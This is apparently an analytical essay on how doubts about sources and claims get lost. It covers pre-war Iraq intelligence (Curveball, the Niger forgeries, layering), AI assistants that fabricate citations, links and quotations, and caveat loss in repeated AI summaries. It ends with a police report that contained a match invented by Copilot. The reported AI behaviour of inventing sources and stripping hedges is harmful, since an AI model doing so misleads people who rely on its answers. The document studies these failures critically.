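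On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell used claims from Curveball and the known fabricator from the exile group in a speech to the UN Security Council. Powell had spent several days trying to remove doubtful material, but nobody had told him about the problems with either source. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the fabrication notice attended two meetings on the speech but did not realise that the information under discussion came from the fabricator.

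Officials dispute how high the doubts about Curveball had reached. The division chief says he warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, and mentioned the problem to Tenet by telephone the night before the speech. McLaughlin remembers no such warning, and Tenet says they did not discuss Curveball on the call. The WMD Commission found that criticism of Curveball became milder when officials put it in writing and as it moved up the hierarchy. Caveat loss can therefore affect warnings about a source as well as hedges about a claim.

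Better sharing might not have been enough. CIA analysts who worked on biological weapons knew about many of the early warnings and still believed Curveball. They also knew that satellite images showed a wall across the path his trailers supposedly used, but speculated that Iraq had built it to deceive them. When the CIA finally interviewed Curveball in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. Travel records had already shown that he was abroad at the supposed time of an accident he claimed to have witnessed. The agency withdrew his reports that May, more than a year after the invasion.

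### The Niger documents

The uranium story began in October 2001, when the CIA distributed a report from a foreign intelligence service that Niger planned to send several tons of uranium to Iraq. The CIA's first summary noted that no other source had corroborated this. A second report followed in February 2002, with what was supposedly the exact text of a sales agreement, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. That report attributed the information only to a "foreign government service", without identifying it as the service behind the first report.

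The second report impressed analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) more because it had more detail. When one of them asked about its origin, CIA operations staff told him that it came from a "very credible source". State Department analysts remained doubtful because a French-led consortium controlled Niger's uranium. Within a week the DIA had published a paper whose title stated as fact that Niger had signed an agreement to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium a year. The DIA did not assess the report's credibility in the paper. In a paper written soon afterwards, the CIA was more careful and warned that the information came only from a foreign service.

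After Vice President Dick Cheney asked for more information, the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a retired ambassador, to Niger. A former prime minister told Wilson that he knew of no uranium contract with Iraq. But he said that in 1999 an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium. The trip therefore gave some support to the idea that Iraq was interested in buying uranium, but none to the supposed sale.

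On 9 October 2002, shortly after the agencies finished the estimate, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome a packet of forged documents about the deal. The CIA later concluded that the foreign intelligence service had based its reports on these same documents, so anyone who treated the packet as independent proof of those reports would have counted the same forgery twice.

State Department analysts raised doubts about the documents that month, but CIA weapons analysts did not obtain copies until several months later. Until then, they kept answering officials' questions from the original reporting without mentioning the doubts. On 28 January 2003, Bush told Congress that the British government had learned of Iraqi attempts to buy uranium in Africa. Nobody in the intelligence agencies had asked the White House to remove the line. When the International Atomic Energy Agency received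 the documents, its experts saw at once that they were forgeries. They found forged signatures, wrong official titles and a meeting dated "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. In April, the CIA withdrew the three reports it had received from the foreign service.

The Niger story also helped agencies reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Most agencies thought that Iraq had ordered aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, and the CIA and DIA would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme without that evidence. Experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were for something else, but accepted the same conclusion partly because of the Niger reports, which no other agency relied on. The estimate presented the conclusion as the view of "most agencies", so readers couldn't see that the department had rejected the CIA's main reason for it. If the department's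 experts were right about the tubes, the CIA didn't have enough evidence for its conclusion, and the department's own case was weak without the Niger reports.

A British inquiry led by Lord Butler, a retired head of the civil service, disagreed with part of this account. Fox News' *Raw Data* reproduces its conclusions. Butler's team found that Britain had intelligence from several different sources that Iraqi officials had visited Niger in 1999 to acquire uranium. They considered this credible because uranium made up almost three-quarters of Niger's exports. They agreed there was no conclusive evidence of a purchase, but Britain had never claimed one. They also argued that the forged documents did not undermine Britain's assessment, because Britain did not have them when it made that assessment. The Los Angeles Times' *Merit Seen in Claims That Iraq Sought Uranium* reported that Butler and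 the Senate committee had both found the claim better supported than most people believed.

Butler is right to distinguish seeking uranium from buying it, since forged evidence of a sale does not prove that Iraq never sought any. The argument about the documents is weaker. The CIA had received reports based on the forgeries, and Britain could have too, even without the documents themselves. If at least one of Britain's several sources had no link to the forgeries, that would settle the matter, but Butler's published conclusions do not identify the sources. In June 2003, the CIA decided that it no longer had enough other reporting to conclude that Iraq had sought uranium abroad.

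### Layering

A claim can also seem more certain as analysts build new judgments on it. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence uses the term "layering" for basing an assessment mainly on earlier judgments, with little new reporting. The committee considers layering legitimate if analysts carry the accumulated uncertainty forward. *Senators Find Fault With Pre-war Iraq Intelligence* (2004) quotes a narrower description that the committee's chairman, Pat Roberts, gave when its report was released. He described layering as a process in which the qualifications disappear and only the judgment remains.

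Analysts built the estimate's claims about chemical weapons this way. Satellite images showed a type of tanker truck that Iraq had once used when moving chemical weapons. Analysts judged from the trucks and other signs that Iraq was moving such weapons again, and then that it must have resumed production. They also concluded that Iraq had as much as 500 tons of chemical agents, much of it added in the past year. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three steps had a 70 percent chance of being right if the previous one was: that the trucks indicated chemical weapons activity, that the activity involved moving munitions, and that moving munitions meant new production. The whole chain would then have had only a 34 percent chance of being right, but an analyst who treated the first two steps as settled would have put the chance at 70 percent.

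Another problem with the first layer was that the analysts did not know how much American satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites had grown. It more than doubled between 2001 and 2002, and the WMD Commission explains that some of the apparent increase in truck activity may simply have come from taking more photographs.

Layering also spread errors from one subject to another. A senior analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had begun to doubt that Iraq had much of a chemical weapons programme. Curveball's reports changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. A policymaker who read both conclusions might have thought they supported each other, without knowing that confidence in one had come partly from the other.

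### Grading the source and the claim

The two-part NATO grade described earlier is called the Admiralty system. It rates the source with a letter and the information with a number. In the middle grades, C means the source is fairly reliable and D means it is not usually reliable, while 3 means the information is possibly true and 4 means it is doubtful. The ratings are separate so that analysts don't believe a story just because they trust its source, or vice versa.

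Officials made the first of these mistakes with Curveball, treating credible information as evidence of a reliable source. Defense HUMINT held that if analysts found his information credible, they had validated him as a source. The estimate called him "credible", which apparently meant only that his descriptions were technically plausible, but policymakers could easily have taken it to mean that he was reliable. The foreign intelligence service that warned the CIA in April 2002 judged his information and his reliability separately. It was inclined to believe much of what he said but was not convinced that he was wholly reliable.

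Separate grades alone would not have solved the problem, since analysts tend to give matching letters and numbers anyway. It is also unclear whom the letter should describe when several people or agencies have passed a report along. The analyst who asked about the Niger report heard that the source was "very credible", which may have described the foreign service fairly but gave no information about whoever had produced the documents.

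With three other informants apparently supporting Curveball, an analyst could have given his central claim a 1, the grade for information that other sources confirm. The grade would have been wrong if those informants shared an origin, and it should have fallen when one of them turned out to be a fabricator. But the number does not record which reports justified it, so a later reader would not know that it needed to change. The WMD Commission found a similar gap in the agencies' records, which had no electronic way to trace which finished papers relied on which sources. (Later US directives on sourcing address part of this problem.)

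### How far the comparison with AI holds

Much of this also applies to claims from chatbots. A chatbot's answer may draw on many documents or on one, and the reader often can't tell which. Several chatbots trained on much of the same text resemble intelligence services that all read Curveball's debriefings. People can drop "about" from a chatbot's estimate as easily as officials dropped "we cannot confirm", and then build further estimates on the result. If someone later discovers that the number was invented, the correction may never reach the documents that used it, just as the fabrication notice never reached the original report.

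The comparison is weaker for judging the source. Investigators exposed Curveball by asking where he had been and what he could have seen, and the CIA suspected that he had lied to win permanent asylum. A chatbot that answers from its training has no movements to check and no comparable personal motive to investigate. Its reliability can also vary sharply between subjects, and it may answer the same question differently each time, so a single letter grade would be of little use to an analyst. Testing the chatbot on many questions of the relevant kind would be more useful, and much easier than testing an informant.

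Chatbots are easier to investigate in other ways. The CIA waited four years to interview Curveball, but an official can question a chatbot immediately and does not have to protect an informant's family. She can save the conversation and check whether the system retrieved a document. If it did, she should grade that document and look for the evidence behind it. Otherwise, she should grade the answer F6 until someone finds evidence for it.

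## How AI systems produce claims that look well sourced

Many chatbots now attach links to their answers, but an official who follows a link to grade the underlying document may find that it does not exist, does not contain the claim, or contains the claim but is poor evidence for it. These faults arise at different points in the system, and some take much more work to catch than others.

Many of the examples below come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put questions about the news to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. They asked each assistant to use their own organisation's reporting where possible, then checked the answers against the sources.

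### Where bad citations come from

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. References are easy to imitate this way because they follow a fixed pattern. Suppose the official in the bridge example asks a chatbot without web access for a source for its 30 percent figure. It might offer "Halden (2019), 'Condition of Minor Road Bridges', *Journal of Infrastructure Maintenance* 14(2), 88–103". The article sounds plausible, but in this invented example it doesn't exist, and the model had no way to look it up. The reference for a famous paper usually appears many times in a model's training data, so the model can reproduce it. On an obscure subject, many authors and titles are about equally likely, and the model produces one of them. This is probably also why OpenAI's researchers got three different titles for one dissertation.

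AI systems with web access can still fabricate references. In a study involving several broadcasters, Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT gave Norway's NRK convincing links to pages that did not exist. Some of the invented links in the study pointed to the broadcasters' websites, and NRK worried that readers would think it had removed stories without explanation.

Models make up quotations too. The journalists found significant problems with the quotations in 12 percent of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations. Perplexity's answer about a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors had a section headed "Key Quotes". One of the quotations, from a city council spokesperson, appeared neither in the cited article nor anywhere else the BBC looked. In another, Perplexity changed the union leader's phrase "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation" to "drastic pay reductions of up to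 £8,000 without any compensation". A busy editor might let the altered quotation pass because the union leader did say something similar.

An assistant that can search the web typically copies passages from the search results into the model's input. The model then writes an answer and marks which page supports which sentence. But it can cite a page for a sentence that it wrote from memory or took from a different page. In May 2025, a month after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that he was the current pope and cited Wikipedia's article about Yle. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked what China exports, ChatGPT gave detailed figures, many of which were in neither of the pages it cited. Yle's journalists called such references "ceremonial citations".

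Perplexity correctly found no information on the Georgian broadcaster GPB's website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, but concluded that, according to the website, he had not. It treated the absence of a story on a real site as a denial.

Sometimes the cited page does contain the claim but should not have been used as evidence. Other pages may contradict a bad one if the subject is well covered, but a search on an obscure subject may turn up only one page, leaving the model nothing to compare it with. If a contractor once guessed in a blog post that 30 percent of the region's bridges were too old, a chatbot could cite the post accurately and still present the guess as settled. Someone can also plant the page, as with the invented disease bixonimania, which chatbots described as real. Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds*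 (2026) covers a similar problem with propaganda.

The broadcasters found several such cases even on familiar subjects. Copilot, relying on a 2006 BBC article, told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Gemini drew part of its answer to Radio France's question about Musk's salute from a satirical radio segment, without mentioning that it was satire. It also attributed a claim about Musk's appeal to extremists to a Wikipedia page, which in turn attributed it to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled *Le Monde* article. A reader without a subscription could follow both citations and still not find out who had made the claim.

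A fabricated article is the easiest of these faults to catch, because a search won't find it. A reader has to open the cited page to catch an unsupported citation, and has to know enough about the subject to distrust a poor source that contains exactly what the chatbot attributed to it. If developers eliminate fabricated references first, the remaining errors will be harder to find.

### How often assistants get the news wrong

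The EBU study used 30 questions that audiences had asked. The journalists put them to the free versions of the assistants in late May and early June 2025 and evaluated 2,709 answers in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, and some problem in 81 percent.

| Assistant | Model the BBC listed | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
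|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | Default, version not given | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4o | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | Default, version not given | 30% | 15% |

The assistants were about equally accurate, with significant errors in 18 to 22 percent of answers. They differed mainly in sourcing, where Gemini greatly increased the average rate of problems. Without Gemini, about 34 percent of answers had at least one significant problem of any kind, and about 18 percent had a significant sourcing problem.

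The overall figure for sourcing, 31 percent, covers answers with unsupported citations, answers with no source and answers that misstated where their information came from. About 42 percent of Gemini's answers gave no link to a specific page. In 54 percent, Gemini made a wrong or uncheckable attribution, such as "according to CBC News" above a list of links that did not include CBC. The EBU suggests the journalists' instruction may have caused this, because Gemini responded to "use CBC News sources" by repeating the name. People who ask a question without naming a publisher might see fewer false attributions.

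The journalists who judged the answers worked for the organisations whose reputations were at stake, and the EBU used the results to call on regulators to act. Other judges might have called fewer of the problems significant. A false death toll or a nonexistent link is an error whoever judges it, but judges could disagree about whether an answer gave enough context.

Results also depended heavily on the question. Significant problems other than sourcing appeared in 48 percent of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war and 47 percent of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9 percent of answers about how many countries were hosting the 2026 World Cup. Yle's journalists noticed that assistants often combined articles from different dates, which is especially risky when a death toll is still rising.

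The BBC had asked the same four assistants about the news six months earlier, so it could compare its own results. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 percent of 362 answers to 37 percent of 237. With samples of that size, such a large fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but the fall in the share with accuracy problems, from 31 to 25 percent, could be. The share of Copilot's answers with sourcing problems fell from 27 to 10 percent, while Gemini's stayed at roughly 47 percent.

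Comparing the two rounds does not cleanly measure whether the models improved, because the BBC used paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second. It listed GPT-4o as ChatGPT's model in both rounds, and ChatGPT's accuracy did not improve.

Assistants also declined fewer questions. The journalists recorded 17 refusals in 3,113 questions, or 0.5 percent, compared with 3 percent in the BBC's first round. The EBU cites a similar finding by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. In NewsGuard's tests, chatbots left 31 percent of questions unanswered in August 2024 and none a year later, as they gained access to live web searches. NewsGuard thought this helped explain why they gave more false information about the news. A search nearly always returns something, so a model that might once have declined to answer now has a page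 to base an answer on.

Newer results show that the problem persists. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study by Forum AI, which asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36 percent of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI also found that 90 percent of the election answers had some fault, but that figure combines problems with accuracy, bias and choice of sources. The 36 percent is higher than the EBU's 20 percent for accuracy, but the EBU counted only significant errors and asked about a wider range of news, so the difference does not show that chatbots got worse.

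In July 2026, the EBU was still citing its 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are now old models. Current assistants may well cite sources more accurately, but measuring any improvement would require asking them the same questions and scoring the answers the same way.

Reducing factual errors would not solve the whole problem. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but subtly legitimised conspiracy theories through failures of context and judgement.

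### How caveats disappear

An assistant can also cite the right page but leave out who made the claim. Copilot told the Czech broadcaster ČRo, as a fact, that NATO membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history". Its source was an interview in which a politician, Alexandr Vondra, gave that as his opinion.

A claim often passes through several such summaries. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested what happens when AI systems pass a text along as in the game of telephone. They wrote a 195-word news article about a fictional city council that votes to spend $4.7 million on renovating three libraries. They gave the article to a model and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model, with no memory of the original, received that message and the same instruction, and the process continued for 100 retellings.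 They ran 100 such chains, all with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, and tracked 26 details from the article.

On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 retellings. The text shrank to about 50 words. Some kinds of detail lasted far longer than others:

| Details | Share surviving 100 retellings | Half-life, in retellings |
|---|---|---|
| Place, organisation, sum of money, quantities | 50% or more | Over 100 |
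| Vote count, dates, people's names | 25–50% | 7 to 57 |
| Percentages, claims, hedges, quotations, durations | Under 25% | 1 to 3 |

Ghafouri and Ferrara report that half of the hedges disappeared after one retelling, while the factual assertions they qualified often persisted. They call this "certainty inflation".

The result for hedges depends on only two phrases in one article: a councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase" and the mayor's acknowledgement of concerns about competing priorities. The researchers also tracked three claims, including the councilman's view that the timetable was unrealistic, and these had a half-life of one retelling as well. When a claim and its hedge vanish together, readers of the final version would be too confident in the project rather than in the claim, because they would not know that anyone had objected. The instruction also called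 for the important parts, so the model had to select what to leave out. A different instruction might preserve more.

Few real claims go through 100 AI summaries, so the early losses matter more for institutions. A single summary may be enough to remove a hedge. When the researchers afterwards asked the model for a fuller version of the final text for a human reader, the average number of surviving details barely changed, from 8.7 to 8.8. An official who receives a summary of a summary therefore has to go back to the original document to recover its caveats.

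A second experiment tested the tone of certainty more directly. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from very tentative to absurdly certain ("mathematical fact"). The versions initially scored between 2.4 and 7.2 for certainty on a scale from 0 to 10. After 100 retellings, all ten scored about 4.4. The overconfident versions lost slightly more certainty than the tentative ones gained.

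Retelling makes claims sound equally certain, rather than simply making every claim sound more certain. Before the retellings, a reader could tell from the wording which sweetener text was speculation. Afterwards this was nearly impossible, because the gap between the most and least assertive versions had shrunk from 4.8 points to 0.6. If a ministry receives one AI summary of a rough guess and another of a careful survey, it may no longer be able to tell from the tone which is which.

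Attributions to people were often lost too. On average, about one of the three views in a text on data privacy survived. The model increasingly replaced phrases such as "some observers suggest" with frameworks and numbered lists. Only 59 percent of the final texts still acknowledged that the choice involved trade-offs.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries of scientific papers by ten models with the original texts. They looked for conclusions broader than the research supported, such as "the drug reduces pain" when the paper found only that "the drug reduced pain in these patients". Most of the models overgeneralised even when the researchers asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 percent of cases.

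The odds of containing a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for AI summaries as for summaries written by people. This is a ratio of odds, so the percentages differ by a smaller factor. If people overgeneralised in 10 percent of their summaries, the models would do so in about 35 percent. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, though all of them date from 2025 or earlier.

The irrigation study showed that people lose caveats too. Its results are not comparable with the model's half-life of one retelling, because a scholar who cites a paper usually repeats one claim, while the model had to condense a whole article. But Peters and Chin-Yee compared people and models on the same kind of task, and people did better.

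### Confidence laundering

A claim can gain credibility before any institution has published it. *The Epistemic Suite* (2025) uses the term "confidence laundering" for AI answers that present uncertainty as confident knowledge. It proposes testing for this by changing or removing the main evidence for a claim and asking the model again. If the new answer is just as confident, the confidence did not depend on that evidence.

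As described earlier, *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* applies the term to weak analysis in a professional format. In one illustrative case, 30 school districts adopt a reading programme in 2023, and the state education agency wants to know whether it worked. An analyst asks an AI system for an interrupted time series, a method that compares results before and after a change. The system reports a statistically significant improvement, with the proper diagnostics and a confident paragraph of interpretation. But the state also replaced its reading test that year, and the improvement only reflects the change of test. The data are real and the arithmetic is correct, so the school board cannot see the problem from the output.

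The paper distinguishes confidence laundering from two familiar abuses of statistics. In p-hacking, an analyst tries many versions of an analysis and reports the best one. In HARKing, the analyst looks at the results, then presents a hypothesis that fits them as if it had come first. In confidence laundering, the analyst need not do anything improper, because the system produces the authoritative format automatically.

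That distinction is real, but weak evidence was being presented as strong before AI, as the paper concedes. An honest analyst with ordinary statistical software could apply the wrong method and print a polished table. The paper argues that AI has changed the scale, because running the method used to take some skill and now anyone who can write a prompt can do it. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure how often it happens or how much the format sways an audience.

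The term is still useful because checks for hallucination would miss the reading programme case, which contains no fabricated references or invented figures. Someone who knows about the new test has to ask whether the data suit the method.

The paper also gives a good example of ordinary citation laundering. According to a widely repeated statistic, language models are 34 percent more likely to use words such as "definitely" when they are wrong. People usually credit this to research at MIT in January 2025, but the paper traced it from one company's report to another website, which gave no source. Other research has found that models' stated confidence does not reliably match their accuracy, but nobody seems to have evidence for the 34 percent figure.

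### Semantic laundering

In the earlier "risk assessor" example, an AI agent's software recorded a model's guess as an observation. This fault is semantic laundering, which Romanchuk and Bondar distinguish from hallucination because the guess may be true.

In one of their examples, a medical tool that is really another language model suggests pneumonia and a prescription for amoxicillin, with a confidence of 0.65. The agent's software stores the suggestion as an observation, which lets the agent state the diagnosis outright and omit the 0.65, much as the official in the bridge example dropped the advice to check inspection records. In another example, one agent makes a claim, a second agent calls it correct, and the software records that approval as evidence.

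Romanchuk and Bondar prove that such circular support is unavoidable if the software treats all statements as the same kind of thing, accepts every tool's output as an observation, and lets statements from language models affect how much trust other statements get. The proof is short because the assumptions contain most of the conclusion. It implies that a better model would not remove the circularity, since the software would still record the model's guesses as observations.

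One proposal is to label tools by what they do. An observer, such as a sensor or database, reports the state of the world. A computation tool transforms existing observations, for instance by sorting them. A generator, such as a language model, produces new statements, which the software should never store as observations.

The underlying mistake is old, as the handling of Curveball's reports showed. But semantic laundering is a more specific fault than circular reporting, because an engineer can find and change the line of code that turns a guess into an observation, while a ministry has no comparable line to change.

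The labels would not catch everything. Suppose the ministry enters the 30 percent figure in its bridge database. An agent that queries the database is using an observer tool, so its software would accept the figure as an observation, even though a chatbot made it up. A web search has the same weakness. It can show that a page exists and contains certain words, but not that the words are true or that a person wrote them. Labelling the tool helps only while the claim stays inside one system. When the claim moves to another system, the label has to move with it.

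The software could still record a second model's approval, but as the opinion of a particular model with a known error rate, and let the user decide how much to trust it.

### What readers do with cited answers

Many people trust AI summaries before they see any citation. The EBU quotes BBC research in which just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

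Citations may add to this trust, depending on whose name is on them. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) discusses a survey that linked people's trust in AI answers to the news brands the answers cited. In effect, people extend their trust in the publisher to the answer, which is reasonable if the publisher reported the claim. But Gemini credited CBC News with statements that CBC's journalists could not find in their own reporting, so the broadcaster's reputation lent support to claims it had not made. Publishers can also lose trust as a result. In the BBC research, 42 percent of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors.

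Readers could protect themselves by opening the links, but most apparently don't. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through. Even this probably overstates how many answers get checked, because people tend to exaggerate good habits in surveys, and someone who opens one link in twenty could truthfully say yes. A reader may also click to learn more without checking whether the page supports the sentence that cites it.

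Ghafouri and Ferrara tested how readers respond to AI-processed text when they have no other information. They recruited about 200 people for each experiment and showed them either an original text or a version that had been retold 100 times and then rewritten for human readers. The texts had no citations, so the results concern only fluency.

On a scale from 1 to 7, readers rated the credibility of the tentative sweetener text at 3.8 in the original and 4.4 after the retellings. Their rating of how convincing it was rose from 3.3 to 4.3. They also found its level of confidence more appropriate, although the evidence for the claims had not changed. The overconfident version also gained credibility, from 3.4 to 4.3, after the model toned it down. Readers may have disliked both extremes, and a human editor who moderated the wording might have had the same effect. Despite the higher credibility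 ratings, readers were no more willing to use artificial sweeteners.

Readers noticed some of what was missing from the library article. They rated the retold version less informative than the original, 2.9 against 3.5. Correct answers to four factual questions fell from 81 percent with the original to 42 percent with the retold version, and only 1 percent of the retold version's readers could identify the councilman who had voted against the project. Yet support for the project did not differ significantly between the two groups. Readers can sometimes tell from missing detail that a text is incomplete, but not whether it lost an objection, a source or a date.

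Links are even less useful for spotting bad answers. In the BBC's second round, only one of 237 answers lacked a link to a specific page, while about 88 had a significant problem. Even if the answer without a link was one of those 88, links were almost equally common among good and bad answers. The presence of a link would then have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.01 as evidence that an answer had no significant problem. Readers had to open the link to learn anything more from it.

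## How AI errors enter intelligence assessments

On 24 October 2025, West Midlands Police gave officials in Birmingham a written report on the risks of an upcoming football match. The force wrote that the visiting club, Maccabi Tel Aviv, had last played in Britain against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. That match never took place. The false claim came from a search with Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, and nobody caught the mistake before the report went out.

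The exclusion of Maccabi's supporters from the Birmingham game became a national controversy. Two inquiries have since reconstructed most of what happened. Sir Andy Cooke (2026), then the chief inspector of constabulary, set out preliminary findings in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter to the home secretary based on about 200 documents, 20 interviews and recordings of the main meetings. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) followed in February, after the committee had questioned the chief constable twice.

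Many accounts of the case have an AI error causing the ban. For the invented match, the dates don't fit.

### What the officials knew before the ban

Aston Villa were due to play Maccabi in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. The city council had convened a Safety Advisory Group, in which the police and other bodies advise on an event's safety. The council makes the final decision because it issues the safety certificate.

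The police at first planned to host the away fans, although they had intelligence in early September that some local people were talking of arming themselves. They changed their minds after 1 October, when a chief inspector held a video call with Dutch commanders who had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. There had been serious disorder around that match, including disorder by Maccabi fans and violence against them. Nobody recorded the call. The chief inspector took handwritten notes, turned them into an email sent on 9 October, and disposed of the notes.

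| Date in 2025 | Document or meeting | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October | First oral briefing to the group | Largely accurate; the police prefer to have no away fans |
| 10 October | Letter from a senior officer to the group's chair | Inaccurate claims about Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search |
| 16 October | Second oral briefing | Does not repeat the letter's errors; the group advises excluding away fans |
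| 24 October | Written report | Repeats errors from the letter and adds others; contains the West Ham match |

The group gave its advice eight days before it received the report. It had heard two oral briefings by then, but neither included the West Ham match. The chair asked for a written report only after the advice had drawn heavy public criticism, including from the prime minister. He wanted to use the report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue" and asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it".

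People in the force may still have known about the invented match much earlier. In the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Mike O'Hara, the assistant chief constable who took over the operation on 17 October, discusses the search that produced it. He apparently meant that officers had presented the result at their first planning meeting, when they still expected the fans to come. Cooke also thinks the commanders would have had the report's inaccuracies in mind when they recommended the ban. But the sentence about West Ham, as Cooke quotes it, describes no trouble at the match, so it gave them little reason to fear Maccabi's supporters.

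More importantly, MPs on the committee saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about the Amsterdam disorder had also come from a Copilot query. Some AI-derived material was already in the letter of 10 October, which reached the chair six days before the group gave its advice. The letter put the number of Dutch police at 2,000, and described people "thrown into the river" and disorder "targeted towards Muslim communities". The committee does not identify which of the letter's claims came from the AI search.

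AI may still have played a part in the ban, because the letter could have strengthened the case in the chair's mind. However, the police had stated their preference at least three days earlier and did not repeat the letter's errors in the briefing on 16 October. Neither inquiry estimates how much difference the letter made. The main cause on the police side seems to have been the Dutch call, which a review by the national football policing unit described as the "tipping point".

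### The missed checks

British police run large operations with three levels of command: gold for strategy, silver for tactics and bronze for carrying out particular tasks. For this match, the force had appointed a specialist intelligence bronze commander to gather and assess information from every source. O'Hara told MPs that staff normally assess a piece of intelligence, look for corroboration and give it a code that governs how others may use it.

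The silver commander wrote the report of 24 October without the intelligence bronze commander. Cooke found that some of the material had never passed through the force's intelligence structure, so nobody had properly validated it. The most senior officers still approved the report.

Police had an earlier opportunity to stop the false match. Craig Guildford, the chief constable, told MPs that an officer searched elsewhere only after finding nothing relevant in the national football intelligence system. Guildford was wrong about the search tool, but the head of football policing confirmed that the system had no information on Maccabi's visits to Britain. The club had played there, against Chelsea for example, and nobody had recorded any incidents. The lack of records was useful evidence in the fans' favour, but someone treated it as a gap and filled it with a chatbot's answer.

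The force could have settled the matter by calling West Ham or London's Metropolitan Police. When MPs asked why nobody had called the Met, Guildford replied that the information was wrong and irrelevant, which did not explain why it got into the report.

O'Hara defended the search as open-source research, which police guidance recommends. This is a reasonable defence of looking things up online, but an officer who copies an answer from Copilot without following its links has no source that a colleague can open, unlike one who reads a fixture list on a club's website. Neither inquiry published the query, so it is not clear whether Copilot invented the match or found it on an inaccurate web page, though an interviewee from the force told Cooke's team that it was "an AI hallucination".

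The advisory group was the last check. The committee thought the group should have questioned the police more, since the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. The group accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for a justification afterwards. Members of such groups are understandably reluctant to second-guess the police on public order, and the force had sent an unusually large and senior delegation.

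### The report's other errors

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report. Apart from the West Ham match, all of them concern Amsterdam:

| Claim in the police report | What Cooke's team found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi's last British match was against West Ham | No such match; the result of a Copilot search |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers over several days | No evidence; Dutch commanders gave a figure of 1,200 |
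| Over 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli army | A mixture of several sources, wrongly stated as fact |
| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals; there was no significant disorder outside the city centre |
| Those fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one flag; official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One report of an assault on one driver, plus damage to vehicles |
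| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone threw a *Maccabi* fan into a canal, apparently members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

People could have made most of these mistakes without a chatbot. The Dutch commanders say they mentioned 5,000 officers during the call, but were talking about an Israeli national team match in Paris. Guildford called the number a "professional assumption" about how many officers Amsterdam would have needed over three or four days. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, had investigated the events in Amsterdam himself. He told the committee on 1 December (UK Parliament transcript) that the figure of 500 to 600 fans probably came from adding together two separate groups from the night before the match: 50 to 70 fans who had caused trouble, and about 400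 Israelis who had been in a casino while a crowd waited outside to ambush them.

The force also lost a caveat in a step that did not involve AI. Before the ban, it consulted the Community Security Trust, a charity that protects British Jews. The charity's representative warned that he did not speak for Birmingham's Jewish community and said that a ban would be badly received. The police still told the advisory group that local Jewish groups had raised concerns about the match, and the October report referred to "great concern" among communities that included Jewish ones. The police had not yet consulted local Jewish representatives when they recommended the ban.

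### Confirmation bias

Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and accept it too easily, had influenced the force's assessment. The Home Affairs Committee agreed. The officers expected trouble from Maccabi's fans, so they overstated the fans' part in the Amsterdam disorder and played down threats against them. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism or political interference had influenced individual officers. The committee also found no evidence that antisemitism was a motive, but it could not rule out that political pressure had affected the decision.

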